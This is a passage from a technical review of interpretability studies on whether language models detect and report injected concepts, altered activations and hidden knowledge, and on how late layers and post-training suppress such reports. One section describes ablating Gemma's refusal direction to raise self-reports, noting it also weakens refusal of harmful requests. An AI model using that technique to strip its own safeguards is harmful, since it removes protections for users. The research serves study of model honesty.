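| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | ≈ 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | ≈ 0 | ≈ 0 | 0.002 |
| *Pairs ranked correctly* | | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

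The model was 63 times as likely to generate "BMW" as "Volvo", and it never generated "Volvo Buses" in 1,000 attempts. Yet the probe ranked both correct answers above all the incorrect ones.

In the full study, Gekhman and colleagues tested Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B on about 1,700 questions of four types, covering authors, spouses, manufacturers and record labels. For each question, they sampled 1,000 answers and added the correct one if it was missing. The probe gave a higher K than the best external score in all 12 combinations of model and question type. The average relative difference was 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma.

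In 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every incorrect one even though the model had not generated it once in 1,000 attempts. An answer with a probability of 0.3% would appear at least once in about 95% of sets of 1,000 attempts, so most of these answers must be even less likely. Finding them by sampling more answers would therefore require a lot of computation. Choosing the sampled answer that the probe ranked highest raised accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%. If the correct answer had always been among the candidates, accuracy would have reached 32.0%.

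Gekhman and colleagues trained the probe on 2,000 questions but did not train the external scores, which gives the probe an advantage. Their definition of hidden knowledge requires an internal score to beat every possible external one, but they tested only three. A classifier trained on the output probabilities might do better than those three, as in the toy example by Ravulapalli and Chadha, where the losing logit revealed the truth. The study therefore can't fully distinguish knowledge that doesn't reach the output from knowledge that reaches it but is outweighed.

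The way a question is asked also changes what reaches the output. For every model and type of question tested, the model's probability of calling an answer correct ranked the candidate answers better than its probability of generating them. So some knowledge that seems hidden when a model has to produce an answer becomes available when it only has to check one.

The comparison with injected concepts is also limited because the probe uses a vector computed after the model has processed the candidate answer. When the model is about to answer on its own, its activations may not represent the name "Volvo Buses" at all. The knowledge would then be in the parameters, and the model would fail to retrieve it, rather than retrieve it and lose it before the output. The results also don't show whether the probe's signal weakens in later layers, because the researchers used only the layer that worked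 best on a separate set of questions.

Earlier research used probes to detect errors by classifying individual answers as right or wrong. Orgad and colleagues (2024), for example, used such a probe to choose the best of 30 answers. Gekhman and colleagues point out that these probes may detect uncertainty instead of factual knowledge, since a model can contain information that an answer is doubtful without containing the right one.

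If the correct answers in a probe's training data come mostly from questions about familiar subjects and the wrong ones from questions about obscure subjects, the probe can succeed by recognising whether the model knows anything about the subject. To avoid this, Gekhman and colleagues trained their probe on questions that the model normally answered correctly. They matched each correct answer with a wrong one that the model had produced for the same question under more random sampling. They didn't test how much this improved the probe, but a probe that detects only familiarity with the subject would find it harder to rank answers to a single question.

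### Changes that models don't report

Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, re-examined whether models can report changes to their own activations. The study tested eight open models from seven families, with 0.5 to 15 billion parameters. While a model processed an ordinary benchmark question, Ferrara altered part of its computation, for example by scaling activations or setting them to zero, and then asked the model whether anything had changed. Each altered run had a matching unaltered run on the same question.

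Ferrara used the AUROC to measure how well the answers separated altered runs from unaltered ones. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen altered run scores higher than a randomly chosen unaltered one, with ties counting as half. For yes-or-no scores, it equals the balanced accuracy used for the Qwen injections, so 0.5 is chance.

The largest part of the study was 11,216 pairs of runs on Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral 7B. Alterations raised the rate of "yes" answers by 0.14 percentage points, which gives an AUROC of 0.5007. A statistical test put the advantage over chance below 0.0015. Even the sign of the effect is uncertain, because when Ferrara counted unreadable answers as "no" instead of leaving them out, the models reported a change less often in altered runs than in unaltered ones.

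In the comparison of all eight models, Qwen2.5-7B always answered that nothing had changed, while Mistral reported a change in 95% of altered runs and 90% of unaltered ones. A further 19,520 measurements on three models covered different targets and depths, including single attention heads and changes at layers 8 to 31. The AUROC for detection was 0.5036, and its uncertainty range again included chance (0.5).

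Linear probes could still detect the alterations. Ferrara altered the two models at layer 16 and trained probes at that layer and at later ones.

| | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Layers in the model | 28 | 32 |
| Model's own report (AUROC) | 0.5005 | 0.5011 |
| Probe accuracy at layer 16 | 95.8% | 75.0% |
| Probe accuracy at layers 20 and 24 | 100% | 100% |
| Probe accuracy at layer 31 | No such layer | 100% |

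Each probe was tested on 48 examples, so 95.8% means 46 correct answers and 75.0% means 36. A probe that made no errors in 48 attempts could still have a true error rate of up to about 6%. But in 200 repetitions with shuffled labels, no probe matched the accuracy of the real one. By this measure, the signal becomes easier to read after layer 16, probably because the later layers spread the information to more positions or put it into a form that suits a linear probe.

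The evidence about the end of the network comes only from Mistral. The last probe on Qwen2.5-7B was at layer 24, which leaves four layers unexamined, and the fall in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B occurred even closer to the output. Ferrara also averaged the vectors over the prompt's positions, while the model begins its answer from the last position alone. A probe could therefore detect traces at earlier positions even if they never reached the last one.

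A model of this size can learn to report such changes. Ferrara fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on altered and unaltered runs, using 400 random directions to replace the activations at the first three tokens. The fine-tuned model then answered correctly in all 100 altered runs with new directions and in all 100 unaltered runs. This shows that the test can detect a correct report, but the training may have created the ability, so the result doesn't show that something was suppressing a similar ability in the original model.

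#### A signal in the stated confidence

Some information about the alteration reached the original Qwen2.5-7B's stated confidence, but not its yes-or-no answer. The model answered "no" in all 94 altered and 96 unaltered runs with readable answers, so its answer had an AUROC of 0.5. Its stated confidence averaged 0.62 in altered runs and 0.86 in unaltered ones, and separated the two with an AUROC of 0.647.

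This result calls for some caution because it was the largest of eight, and Ferrara did not correct for selecting it. In GLM-4-9B, the model with the next largest effect, confidence separated the runs with an AUROC of only 0.571, barely above chance. Qwen's confidence could also have fallen without the model detecting the alteration. As with injected concepts, a disturbance may make a model less confident about everything. Asking Qwen for its confidence in answers to unrelated questions would test this.

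The yes-or-no answers may contain a similar signal when the change is random. As a control, Ferrara added random directions to the activations. GLM-4-9B reported a change in 38% of these runs, compared with 6.7% of runs with the intended alteration and 4.5% of untouched runs. By the same measure as before, its answers separate random directions from untouched runs with an AUROC of about 0.67. This calculation uses overall rates instead of matched pairs, and a general push towards "yes" could produce the same result. Still, the finding that reports are at chance applies to the intended alterations and not to every disturbance of a model.

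#### Why the result differs from the Qwen injections

The conflict with the results for Qwen2.5-Coder-32B is smaller than it appears. With the short default prompt, that model's balanced accuracy was also barely above chance. The large effect appeared only with suitable prompts, such as the one that included the document on introspection. Ferrara told the models to act as careful introspection assistants but gave them no such document.

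The models always chose the most probable next token, which could also have hidden large effects. They would answer "no" whether "yes" had a probability of 40% or 0.8%. Neither the answers nor the probes can show whether the information failed to reach the scores for "yes" and "no" or reached them and was outweighed.

The alterations also differed. A steering vector adds a concept that also occurs in ordinary text, while scaling or zeroing activations mostly weakens what is already there, so there is no concept for the model to name. Ferrara's models were also smaller, with at most 15 billion parameters compared with 32 to 72 billion in the Qwen and Llama injection experiments. Ferrara leaves open whether larger models would do better.

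The two studies' findings about fading are also compatible, because the studies measured different things. In Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, the logit-lens probability of "yes" fell, while in Mistral, the accuracy of a trained probe stayed steady. Both patterns could occur in the same model if its last layers lowered the probability of "yes" without removing the information about the change. To find out, researchers would need to run a probe and the logit lens on the same vectors at the last position, and record the final logits of "yes" and "no".

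## What the last layers do to a signal

The last layers of a language model change every signal, whatever it is about. Some of these changes could make "yes" fall in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B even if the model had learned nothing about answering questions about itself. Each change would affect the measurements differently.

### From general content to one word

Pretraining rewards a model for giving high probability to the token that comes next. Information in the middle layers can affect that prediction directly, or later positions can pick it up through attention and use it for their own predictions. The output of the last layer can affect only the prediction of the next token, because later positions can't access it through attention. Training therefore rewards preserving information there only if it helps predict that token.

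In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) deleted single layers or swapped neighbouring ones in GPT-2 and Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. The models kept 72–95% of their original prediction accuracy, except when the change affected the first layer or, in Pythia, the order of the last two. From this and other measurements, they hypothesised that models process text in four stages with fuzzy boundaries. Early layers combine tokens into words and names. The next layers work out features of the text, while the logit lens shows little progress towards a prediction. From about halfway, the model turns these features into candidates for the next word, and the last layers adjust the probabilities.

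*A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (2026) found similar stages in models that run the same block of layers several times. In one of these models, Ouro, the repeated block contains neurons that make particular words more or less likely, so the first layers of each new pass have to turn a word prediction back into more general content.

If this conversion weakens a signal, the general content should fade as the next word gets stronger, as when an English word gives way to its French translation. That could explain why a word like "cat" fades when the model is about to write something else. It doesn't explain why "yes" fades, because "yes" and "no" are both candidates for the next word, and the conversion should strengthen one of them but doesn't determine which.

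### Components that write against a favoured word

A feed-forward block has thousands of neurons, and each adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, scaled by how active the neuron is. Multiplying that vector by the unembedding shows how the neuron affects the logit of every word. Some neurons, called prediction neurons, strongly raise the logits of a few words and hardly affect the rest. Others, called suppression neurons, strongly lower the logits of a few words.

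Lad and colleagues counted prediction neurons and suppression neurons in 11 models. Prediction neurons appear around the middle of the network and are most common about 85% of the way through, which would be layer 54 in a 64-layer model. Suppression neurons outnumber them in the last few layers. The fall of "yes" in the Qwen model happens at a similar depth, but this is weak evidence of a link because many other things change there too.

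Suppression can make a prediction more confident by lowering the scores of the alternatives, or less confident by lowering the score of the top token. In some Pythia models, the uncertainty of the logit-lens prediction rises again in the final layers, which suggests that the top token loses probability to the alternatives. The late attention heads that Halawi and colleagues found similarly made correct labels less likely.

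The activity of suppression neurons can also depend closely on the text. Lad and colleagues trained probes on single neurons to predict whether the next token would be the ending "ing". The best probes used suppression neurons and were about as accurate as the model itself. The probes had an easier task because they only had to choose between two classes, but their accuracy shows that these neurons do more than lower a word's score by a constant amount.

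Attention heads can suppress words too. In 2023, McDougall and colleagues described a "copy suppression" head in GPT-2 Small. When earlier layers favour a word that has already occurred in the text, the head attends to that occurrence and lowers the word's logit. In the Qwen experiment, "yes" and "no" have both just occurred, because the prompt tells the model to begin with "The answer is yes" or "The answer is no", and "yes" is favoured at layer 60. A copy-suppression head would therefore lower "yes" more than "no". Pearson-Vogel and colleagues did not examine individual heads, so it is unknown whether the model has one that does this.

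*Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (2025) compares the direction each neuron detects with the direction it writes. "Enrichment" neurons write roughly what they detect, while "depletion" neurons, which occur in later layers, write the opposite. The paper suggests that depletion neurons belong to the late stages of prediction but does not run the ablation experiments needed to test this.

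Copy suppression and depletion both respond to the strength of the signal, so they would lower "yes" more in runs with an injection than in runs without one. This would shrink the gap between the two kinds of run, whereas a constant push would leave it unchanged. In either case, switching off the responsible components should bring "yes" back.

### Normalisation

A signal can also weaken although nothing writes against it, because the model divides the residual vector by its size before applying the unembedding. The difference between the logits of "yes" and "no" is

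d = (w · h) / size(h)

where h is the residual vector, size(h) is the root mean square of its entries, and w is the unembedding column for "yes" minus the column for "no", with the learned factors included.

In the first section's invented example, d was +6 with an injection and +1 without one just before the last layers. Suppose the last layers add nothing along w, but add so much in other directions that the vector h becomes four times as large. The product w · h stays the same and the divisor quadruples, so d falls to +1.5 with the injection and +0.25 without it. The table compares this with other changes.

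| Change in the last layers | d with injection | d without injection | Gap | P(yes) with and without injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | +6 | +1 | 5 | 99.8% and 73% |
| Vector grows fourfold | +1.5 | +0.25 | 1.25 | 82% and 56% |
| Components cancel three quarters of w · h | +1.5 | +0.25 | 1.25 | 82% and 56% |
| Constant push of −10 | −4 | −9 | 5 | 1.8% and 0.01% |
| Constant push of −10 and fourfold growth | −1 | −2.25 | 1.25 | 27% and 10% |

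Growth of the vector and cancellation of the signal give the same logits, but before the division, growth leaves w · h unchanged while cancellation makes it smaller. An investigator who records both w · h and the size of the vector at each layer can therefore tell them apart without further experiments.

Normalisation divides by a positive number, so it can't change which of two words is ahead. In the Qwen model, "yes" leads a few layers before the end, but with the short prompt, "no" leads at the output. Normalisation may have contributed to the fall in the score of "yes", but the reversal requires a component that lowers that score or raises the score of "no".

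The vector plausibly grows near the end of the model. In all 11 models that Lad and colleagues examined, the output of the feed-forward blocks was largest in the final layers. But a large output can also cancel part of what is already in the vector, so this finding doesn't establish growth in those 11 models or in the Qwen model.

### Directions that the unembedding barely reads

Some models appear to use normalisation to control their confidence. In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) studied neurons in the last feed-forward block that write large vectors but hardly affect any logit directly. They decomposed the unembedding of GPT-2 Small into 768 perpendicular directions, ordered by how strongly each affects the logits. From about the 755th direction on, the effect is close to zero. The neurons write almost exclusively into these last directions,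 which are called the effective null space.

Some neurons in the last layers make the vector larger. The final normalization then divides it by a larger number, which shrinks all the logits but hardly changes the ranking of the words. Researchers call these entropy neurons because they make the probabilities more even. To check the mechanism, Stolfo and colleagues replaced each neuron's activity with its average, once letting the divisor change and once holding it fixed. Holding it fixed made no significant difference for 100 random neurons, but it removed much of the effect for six entropy neurons. They also found entropy neurons in models from other families, including Llama 2 7B.

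Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, tested this explanation by removing normalisation from GPT-2 models. They replaced the divisor with a fixed number in one place after another and fine-tuned the models to adjust them to the change. Replacing the activity of three entropy neurons with its average made the original GPT-2 Medium's predictions worse, but had no effect on the version without normalisation. That version's predictions were also more confident, with their average entropy falling from 2.86 to 2.53. Ordinary fine-tuning also weakened the neurons' effect but didn't eliminate it.

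Baroni and colleagues also measured the error from treating the divisor as a constant when splitting a logit into separate contributions. In GPT-2 Small, the estimated effects of attention heads were off by an average of 49% of their true size. Anyone who used this method to find the components that lower "yes" would need to confirm the result by removing those components.

Entropy neurons seem to change little after pretraining. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) compared base and post-trained versions of Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B and found largely the same entropy neurons in both, with very similar weights. If the fall of "yes" turns out to depend on post-training, a change in these neurons' weights is unlikely to be the cause. Post-training could still change how active the neurons are on a given question.

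The activity of entropy neurons may also depend on whether the model is copying. Stolfo and colleagues found that induction heads, which continue sequences that have already occurred in the text, influence these neurons. *Context Copying Modulation* (2025) follows up by examining whether entropy neurons regulate copying from the prompt. This could matter for the Qwen experiment, where the model must answer with a word or number that has just appeared in the prompt.

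The directions that the unembedding barely reads can also carry information. *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks* (Cancedda, 2024) found that signals in these directions are responsible for attention sinks, tokens that draw attention from many other positions. Such a signal can affect other positions while hardly changing the logits at its own. A probe on the last layer would find it, but the logit lens would not. An injection signal outside this small space can also be missing from the answer, since most other directions don't directly affect the choice between "yes" and "no" either.

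### Content that a model can put into words

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) argues that only a small part of what a model represents is in a form the model can report. Its main tool is the Jacobian lens, which estimates what a vector at an earlier layer would, on average, make the model say now or later.

A Jacobian is a table of sensitivities. Here it gives, for every number in the vector at layer l, how much a small change in it would alter every number in the final vector, at the same position or a later one. The researchers calculated these tables for 1,000 prompts and averaged them over prompts and positions:

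J_l = average of (change in h_final / change in h_l)

Multiplying a vector by J_l translates it into the form of the last layer, after which the model's own final steps turn it into word probabilities:

reading at layer l = softmax(W · norm(J_l h_l))

If J_l left the vector unchanged, this method would be the logit lens. The tuned lens also transforms the vector, but it is trained to match the model's output, whereas J_l comes from causal effects inside the model. Averaging separates what a vector generally makes the model more likely to say from its effect in one particular sentence.

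In one example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting that hung crookedly. Partway through the word "crookedly", the lens gave "orange" as the top word over a range of layers, then switched to "edly", the rest of the word, in the final layers. The fruit signal faded there because the model was writing something else, not because anything had gone wrong.

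#### Which part of a concept reaches the report

The lens defines a direction in activation space for each vocabulary token at each layer. Gurnee and colleagues call the combinations of a few such directions the J-space. It accounts for at most 10% of the variance in the model's activations. They compare it to the global workspace proposed in neuroscience, a shared store that receives only a small fraction of what the brain processes and makes it available to many other processes.

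They then split concept vectors, built much like Lindsey's, into a part inside the J-space and a remainder. The J-space part carried only 6–7% of a vector's variance. They rescaled both parts to the same size and injected each while the model read the user's message. The J-space part led the model to name the concept nearly as often as the pure lens directions did. The remainder rarely did, even at several times the strength, and its effect almost disappeared when they kept the concept from re-entering the J-space in later layers. They measured this at the point where the model names the thought, so the result concerns identification more than detection.

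Part of this result follows from the method. The lens selects directions for their average effect on output words, so they should affect output words more than other directions. A test with unspoken intermediate steps is less circular. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model has to identify the spider without writing the word. When the researchers swapped the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 90 such prompts, swapping the J-space part of the intermediate concept produced the new answer 61% of the time, while swapping the remainder produced it 28% of the time. The rate for the remainder fell to 6% when the researchers held the J-space part fixed.

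How the model uses information depends on the task. After a passage in Spanish, replacing "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space made the model name French as the language of the passage, but it still continued the text in fluent Spanish. In a similar experiment, when the model only had to break lines of text at the right place, it clearly used the line length, but no number appeared under the lens. When it was asked for the length, numbers appeared. A question can therefore affect whether information the model already has takes a form it can report. This might help explain why detection in the Qwen model depends so much on the prompt, but nobody has measured its J-space under the different prompts.

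#### The band of layers

In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the J-space holds persistent content from about 38% to 92% of the way through the network. Before that, the lens gives mostly noise, though these layers may hold reportable content that it can't read. In the last few layers, the lens's accuracy at predicting the next token rises sharply, and its top words change from one position to the next.

If the same proportions held for Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, the band would run from about layer 24 to layer 59. "Yes" emerges inside it, peaks near its end and falls in the layers that prepare the next word. But the researchers sampled only 25 layers, equivalent to one every two or three layers in a 64-layer model. That spacing could miss a fall as short as the one in the Qwen model, and the boundary might lie elsewhere in a different model. The lens also covers only concepts that match a single vocabulary token,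 and its developers describe it as an incomplete picture of what a model can report.

### Signals that form too late

Information may also be in a usable form but arrive after the layers that would have used it. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) studied this with preferences a model learns in training, in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*. They trained Qwen3-32B to make choices on behalf of 100 fictional characters. One of them, Gregor Samsa, chooses between washing machines according to five hidden weights for attributes such as noise and price. The training data contained only the choices. In separate conversations, the researchers asked the model to state the weights as numbers.

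They compared the weights the model stated with the weights they inferred from its choices. At an early checkpoint, the choices already followed the hidden weights well, with a correlation of 0.82, but the stated weights correlated with the inferred ones at only 0.25. At a later checkpoint, these correlations were 0.92 and 0.83. The model had learned to describe its preferences accurately without any training on descriptions.

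To find out what had changed, Atkinson and colleagues removed the trained changes to the model one layer after another. The later checkpoint responded to these removals 5 to 6 layers earlier than the early checkpoint did, which suggests that the preferences had moved to earlier layers. They propose that the model can describe a preference only if it is stored in a layer early enough for existing mechanisms to put it into words.

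They tested this more directly on Qwen3-14B, which didn't learn to describe its preferences when they trained all 40 layers. When they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 layers, its descriptions became much more accurate. This is stronger evidence than the comparison of checkpoints because the researchers controlled where the model could store the preferences.

In a further experiment, they trained 32 pairs of models, each on a new character. One model of each pair started from the early checkpoint and the other from the later one. In the models that described their choices accurately, layer 38 mattered most both for making choices and for describing them. In the others, layer 38 mattered most for descriptions, but layer 49 mattered most for choices. All the accurate models came from the later checkpoint, so another effect of longer training could have contributed to the difference.

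These preferences are stored in a model's parameters, whereas an injected concept is a temporary change to its activations, but the timing problem could be similar. Hahami and colleagues' model could locate early injections but not late ones, and vgel found that Qwen2.5-Coder-32B could hardly name a concept even when its answer already began with "yes". Perhaps the information about the concept reaches the last position too late for the layers that turn concepts into words. To test this, researchers could copy the vector from a late layer into an earlier layer at the same position, rerun the layers that follow, and see whether the model names the concept.

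By layer 60, the signal has already formed and the lens decodes it as "yes", so late arrival can't explain why "yes" falls after that layer.

### Why identification falls as well

A push towards denial might seem to explain everything that happens in the last layers of the Qwen model. But the mutual information between injected and reported concepts also falls there, even though Pearson-Vogel and colleagues excluded the answer "no injection" from the calculation. The ratio between the probabilities of any two other answers depends only on the difference between their logits:

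P(i) / P(j) = e^(logit i − logit j)

This ratio and the mutual information stay the same however much the last layers raise "no injection". Raising only this answer therefore can't be the whole cause. At least one other change must reduce the information that the remaining nine numbers carry about the concept.

Normalisation could lower the mutual information without destroying any information. Suppose that at layer 62 the number of the injected concept leads each of the eight others by 4 logits. Its probability is then 87%, and the mutual information is 2.24 bits. If the vector grows fourfold, normalisation shrinks the lead to 1 logit. The probability falls to 25% and the mutual information to 0.11 bits, although the right number still comes first in every trial. Even doubling the vector would reduce the mutual information to 0.61 bits. The push towards "no injection" could contribute, because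 a component that writes a large vector in favour of that answer also increases the divisor for all the other answers.

Copy suppression is another possible cause. The prompt's list contains all the numbers, so a copy-suppression head would lower the score of whichever number scored highest after the earlier layers. Depletion neurons could have the same effect. Unlike normalisation, either could also change which number ranks first.

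A fixed bias towards certain numbers, mentioned earlier as a possible cause, could come from the token frequency neurons that Stolfo and colleagues found. These neurons raise or lower each word's logit in proportion to the logarithm of how common the word is, and 1 is more common in text than 9.

Finally, the conversion into a single word may discard differences between unlikely answers. If the model is about to output "no injection", how it ranks the other nine numbers hardly affects how well it predicts the next token, so training does little to preserve that ranking.

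Pearson-Vogel and colleagues did not test any of these explanations, but their data might already narrow them down, because they recorded the probability of every number at each layer. If the injected concept ranks first among the nine as often at the output as at layer 62, the fall in mutual information comes mostly from a change in scale, which normalisation would produce. If it ranks first less often, the last layers must have changed the order. After correcting for a bias towards certain numbers, researchers could switch off individual heads and neurons to see whether they suppress the favoured number.

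## The learned default of answering no

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues suggest three possible causes for the late fall of "yes" in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, but they tested none of them.

The model may have learned to answer "no" during post-training, the stage after pretraining in which developers teach it to behave as an assistant, partly from human judgments of its answers. The people judging may have penalised claims to unusual abilities, and safety training may have discouraged claims of self-awareness. Pretraining may also contribute. Few texts describe a language model that correctly reports its own internal state, so "yes" may be an unlikely continuation, and the model may have picked up the idea that AI assistants can't introspect. Or the question may be so unfamiliar that the model falls back on a cautious "no".

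Comparing a model with its base version, which has completed only pretraining, can help separate these explanations. The base version should already answer "no" by default if the habit comes from pretraining, but not if it comes from post-training. If the cause is unfamiliarity, both versions should answer "no", unless models learn this kind of caution only in post-training. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues call this comparison the most direct test of the first explanation, but they haven't run it on Qwen. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar comparison on two other models and traces the "no" in one of them to specific components.

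### Gates and evidence carriers in Gemma

Most of their experiments used Gemma 3 27B. They injected 500 concepts at layer 37 of 62, asked Lindsey's question and had another model grade the sampled answers. Gemma reported 38% of the injections on average, but the rate varied widely between concepts. It reported 55 concepts at least 90% of the time and never reported 63 others. For example, it reported "garlic" in every trial and "silk" and "mirrors" in none.

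The model gave no false positives when the prompt numbered the trial from 1 to 10. With some other numbers, it reported thoughts that nobody had injected. For example, "Trial 30" reliably made it report a thought about apples.

To find where the model settles on an answer, Macar and colleagues replaced the output of one block at a time with its average output in runs without an injection. Replacing the output of layer 45's feed-forward block lowered detection the most, from 39.0% to 24.2%. It was also the only block whose output clearly increased reports of an injection when copied from an injected run into a run without one. Replacing whole attention blocks had little effect.

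They then looked inside the feed-forward blocks with transcoders. A transcoder is a separately trained network that imitates a feed-forward block using a large number of features, each of which writes a fixed direction into the residual stream. The effect of a feature on the choice between "yes" and "no" is roughly

push towards "yes" = activity of the feature × (its direction · w)

where w is again the unembedding column for "yes" minus the column for "no". Macar and colleagues selected the 200 features with the strongest push towards "no" and called them gates. Most of these features lie in layers 45 to 61, and many of them are also active in ordinary text just before or during a negative answer to a question.

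A typical gate is most active without an injection. Its activity falls as the steering gets stronger, whether the researchers add or subtract the steering vector. A single feature can't produce this pattern, so Macar and colleagues searched earlier layers for features that weaken the gates. They found hundreds of thousands of "evidence carriers", most of them in the layers directly after the injection. Each carrier responds to steering in a particular direction. Some are specific, such as one for geological terms that responds to "granite", while others respond to general features of text, such as interjections.

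No small group of carriers matters much, but together they have a large effect on the gates. When Macar and colleagues removed all the carriers that feed the most important gate, its activity in injected runs roughly doubled, from about 1,700–2,300 to 3,800–5,950. An injection therefore activates many weak carriers, which together make the gates less active. This weakens the push towards "no" and allows the model to answer "yes".

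The table shows what happened when the researchers changed the gates directly.

| Type of run | Change to the gates | What they measured | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injected | Set to their values without an injection | Detection | 39.5% | 10.1% |
| Injected, with "yes" already written | Set to their values without an injection | Naming the concept | 57.7% | 46.2% |
| Not injected | Set to their values with an injection | False reports of an injection | 0% | up to 25.1% |

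The paper calls the change in the first two rows "ablation", meaning that the gates are returned to their values without an injection. The gates are most active at those values, so this change switches them back on, whereas ablating a component usually means switching it off. Detection falls because the gates again push the model towards "no". They prevent the model from reporting injections, although the usual meaning of "ablation" would suggest that they help it detect them.

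Resetting the gates removed about three quarters of the detections but only a fifth of the correct names, so Gemma must identify concepts largely through another mechanism. Resetting the 200 features that most favour "yes" had no meaningful effect on detection. Gemma seems to answer "yes" mainly because the push towards "no" weakens.

This also suggests why Gemma misses some injections. Gemma never reported the injection of "monuments", although the carriers still reduced the activity of the main gate, apparently by too little. If so, some of the evidence affects the answer but is outweighed. However, this gate's activity had a correlation of only −0.23 with detection, so it explains little of why Gemma detects some concepts more often than others.

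A simple push towards "yes" can't account for all of these results. Macar and colleagues steered the model with the difference between two concepts' vectors, then with the opposite of that difference. If detection depended on a single direction that favours "yes", at most one of the two could trigger it. Yet both triggered detection in 23.3% of pairs when the model usually detected the concepts, compared with 3.2% when it usually missed them.

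### What post-training adds

The base version of Gemma 3 27B reported detecting an injection in 42.3% of runs without one. With an injection, it did so in 39.5–41.7% of runs at all but the highest strength. The base model therefore lacks the default "no", which is evidence against the default coming from pretraining in Gemma. Unfamiliarity alone can't explain the default either, because the question was presumably no more familiar to the base model than to the post-trained one.

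Equal averages don't prove that the base model is insensitive to injections, because it could answer "yes" more often for some concepts and less often for others. But the internal measurements also suggest that post-training built most of the mechanism. No feed-forward block stands out in the base model, and its main gate responds much less to injections. Macar and colleagues' abstract describes the circuit as absent from base models, although their results show that this gate's response is weaker, not completely absent.

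To find out which part of post-training matters, they tested OLMo-3.1-32B, whose developers have published the model after each stage. Supervised fine-tuning follows pretraining and trains the model to imitate example answers. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) comes next and uses pairs of answers to train the model to raise the probability of the preferred one relative to the rejected one. Both before and after supervised fine-tuning, OLMo often reported injections that hadn't happened. After DPO, it almost never did, and it detected some of the real injections.

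Macar and colleagues then took the version from before DPO and trained it on 5,000 ordinary preference pairs in several ways.

| Further training | Detection rate minus false positive rate |
|---|---|
| None | −11.5 points |
| Imitating the preferred answers | −13.5 points |
| DPO | +14.4 points |
| Another method that compares the two answers | +14.3 points |
| DPO with randomly swapped preferences | +0.6 points |
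| DPO with reversed preferences | −21.8 points |

The model has to learn from the contrast between better and worse answers, because training on only the good ones doesn't help. But the gain is modest, since a difference of 14.4 points corresponds to a balanced accuracy of 57%.

The values could be negative even if the model never detected an injection and denied it. The grader counted incoherent answers as "no", and steering can make answers incoherent, so a model that often says "yes" at random would appear to say it less often under injection. Part of the improvement from −11.5 to +14.4 may therefore come from the model no longer saying "yes" at random.

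The subject of the preference pairs mattered surprisingly little, since training on any one of the eight subjects produced a gain. Multilingual pairs alone gave +14.9 points and mathematics alone +7.8. Safety pairs alone gave +3.8, the lowest of the eight, and leaving them out of the full mixture still gave +11.5. So OLMo can learn to distinguish injected runs from others without safety training that discourages claims of self-awareness. Macar and colleagues did not find out how preference training does this. In Gemma, preference training explains only a small part of the result, because their own DPO training of the base model reached +4.6 points at best, compared with +38.2 for Google's post-trained version.

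The base models often said "yes", but their answers didn't distinguish runs with an injection from runs without one. Post-training made "no" the default and made the exceptions depend on the injection. These results don't fit the idea that models can detect injections after pretraining and then learn to hide that they can.

### Detection below the threshold

Post-trained models can still detect more than they report. Gemma has a "refusal direction", a direction in its activations that is linked to declining harmful requests. Macar and colleagues suspected that it also makes the model deny having thoughts. At a lower steering strength than in the experiments above, removing this direction had the following effects:

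- detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%
- detection with the correct concept rose from 4.6% to 24.1%
- false positives rose from 0% to 7.3%.

The first change is a shift of about 2.7 logits towards "yes". The same shift would raise a false positive rate of 0.5% to 7.3%. Unless the researchers ran many hundreds of trials without an injection, a count of zero doesn't rule out an initial rate of 0.5%. Removing the refusal direction may therefore have made "yes" more likely by the same amount in all runs, without making the model better at telling runs with an injection from runs without one. In that case, the evidence of the injection was already in the scores for "yes" and "no", but a constant push towards "no" outweighed it.

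Removing the refusal direction also improved detection in four other models, with peak gains of at least 14.6 points after subtracting false positives. At lower strengths, the average gain in OLMo was negligible. Removing a random direction did not have the same effect. The gates in Gemma kept their usual pattern after the refusal direction was removed, so that direction seems to be a separate source of "no". Removing it also weakens a model's refusal of harmful requests, so the method is useful as an experiment but not as a practical way to get better self-reports.

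Macar and colleagues also tested learned denial by training five models on about 1,000 preference pairs each. In one version, the preferred answers affirmed that the model has something that plays the role of feelings, and the rejected answers denied it. Training on these pairs improved detection in all five models at the lower strength, while false positives stayed near zero. Training models to sound emotional produced many false positives, and training them to sound uncertain had no effect, so the improvement depended on the content of the answers and not just their style. This is the most direct support for the idea that learned denials of inner states suppress correct reports, though none of the five models was Qwen2.5-Coder-32B.

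In another experiment, researchers trained a single bias vector, which they added to Gemma's activations in every run. Training rewarded correct reports for 400 concepts. On 100 new concepts, the best version raised the detection rate by 75 percentage points and the rate of both detecting an injection and identifying its concept by 55, with no false positives. The vector is the same with and without an injection, so it contains no information about whether one took place. It can only change how the model uses information that the injection provides.

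This is strong evidence that Gemma's usual answers leave much of that information unused, but it doesn't show that the vector restores the original mechanism. With the bias vector, the main gate was less active, and features in later layers contributed more to the answer. Macar and colleagues suggest that the vector mainly makes the model more assertive when there is something to report.

### Revealing an ability or creating one

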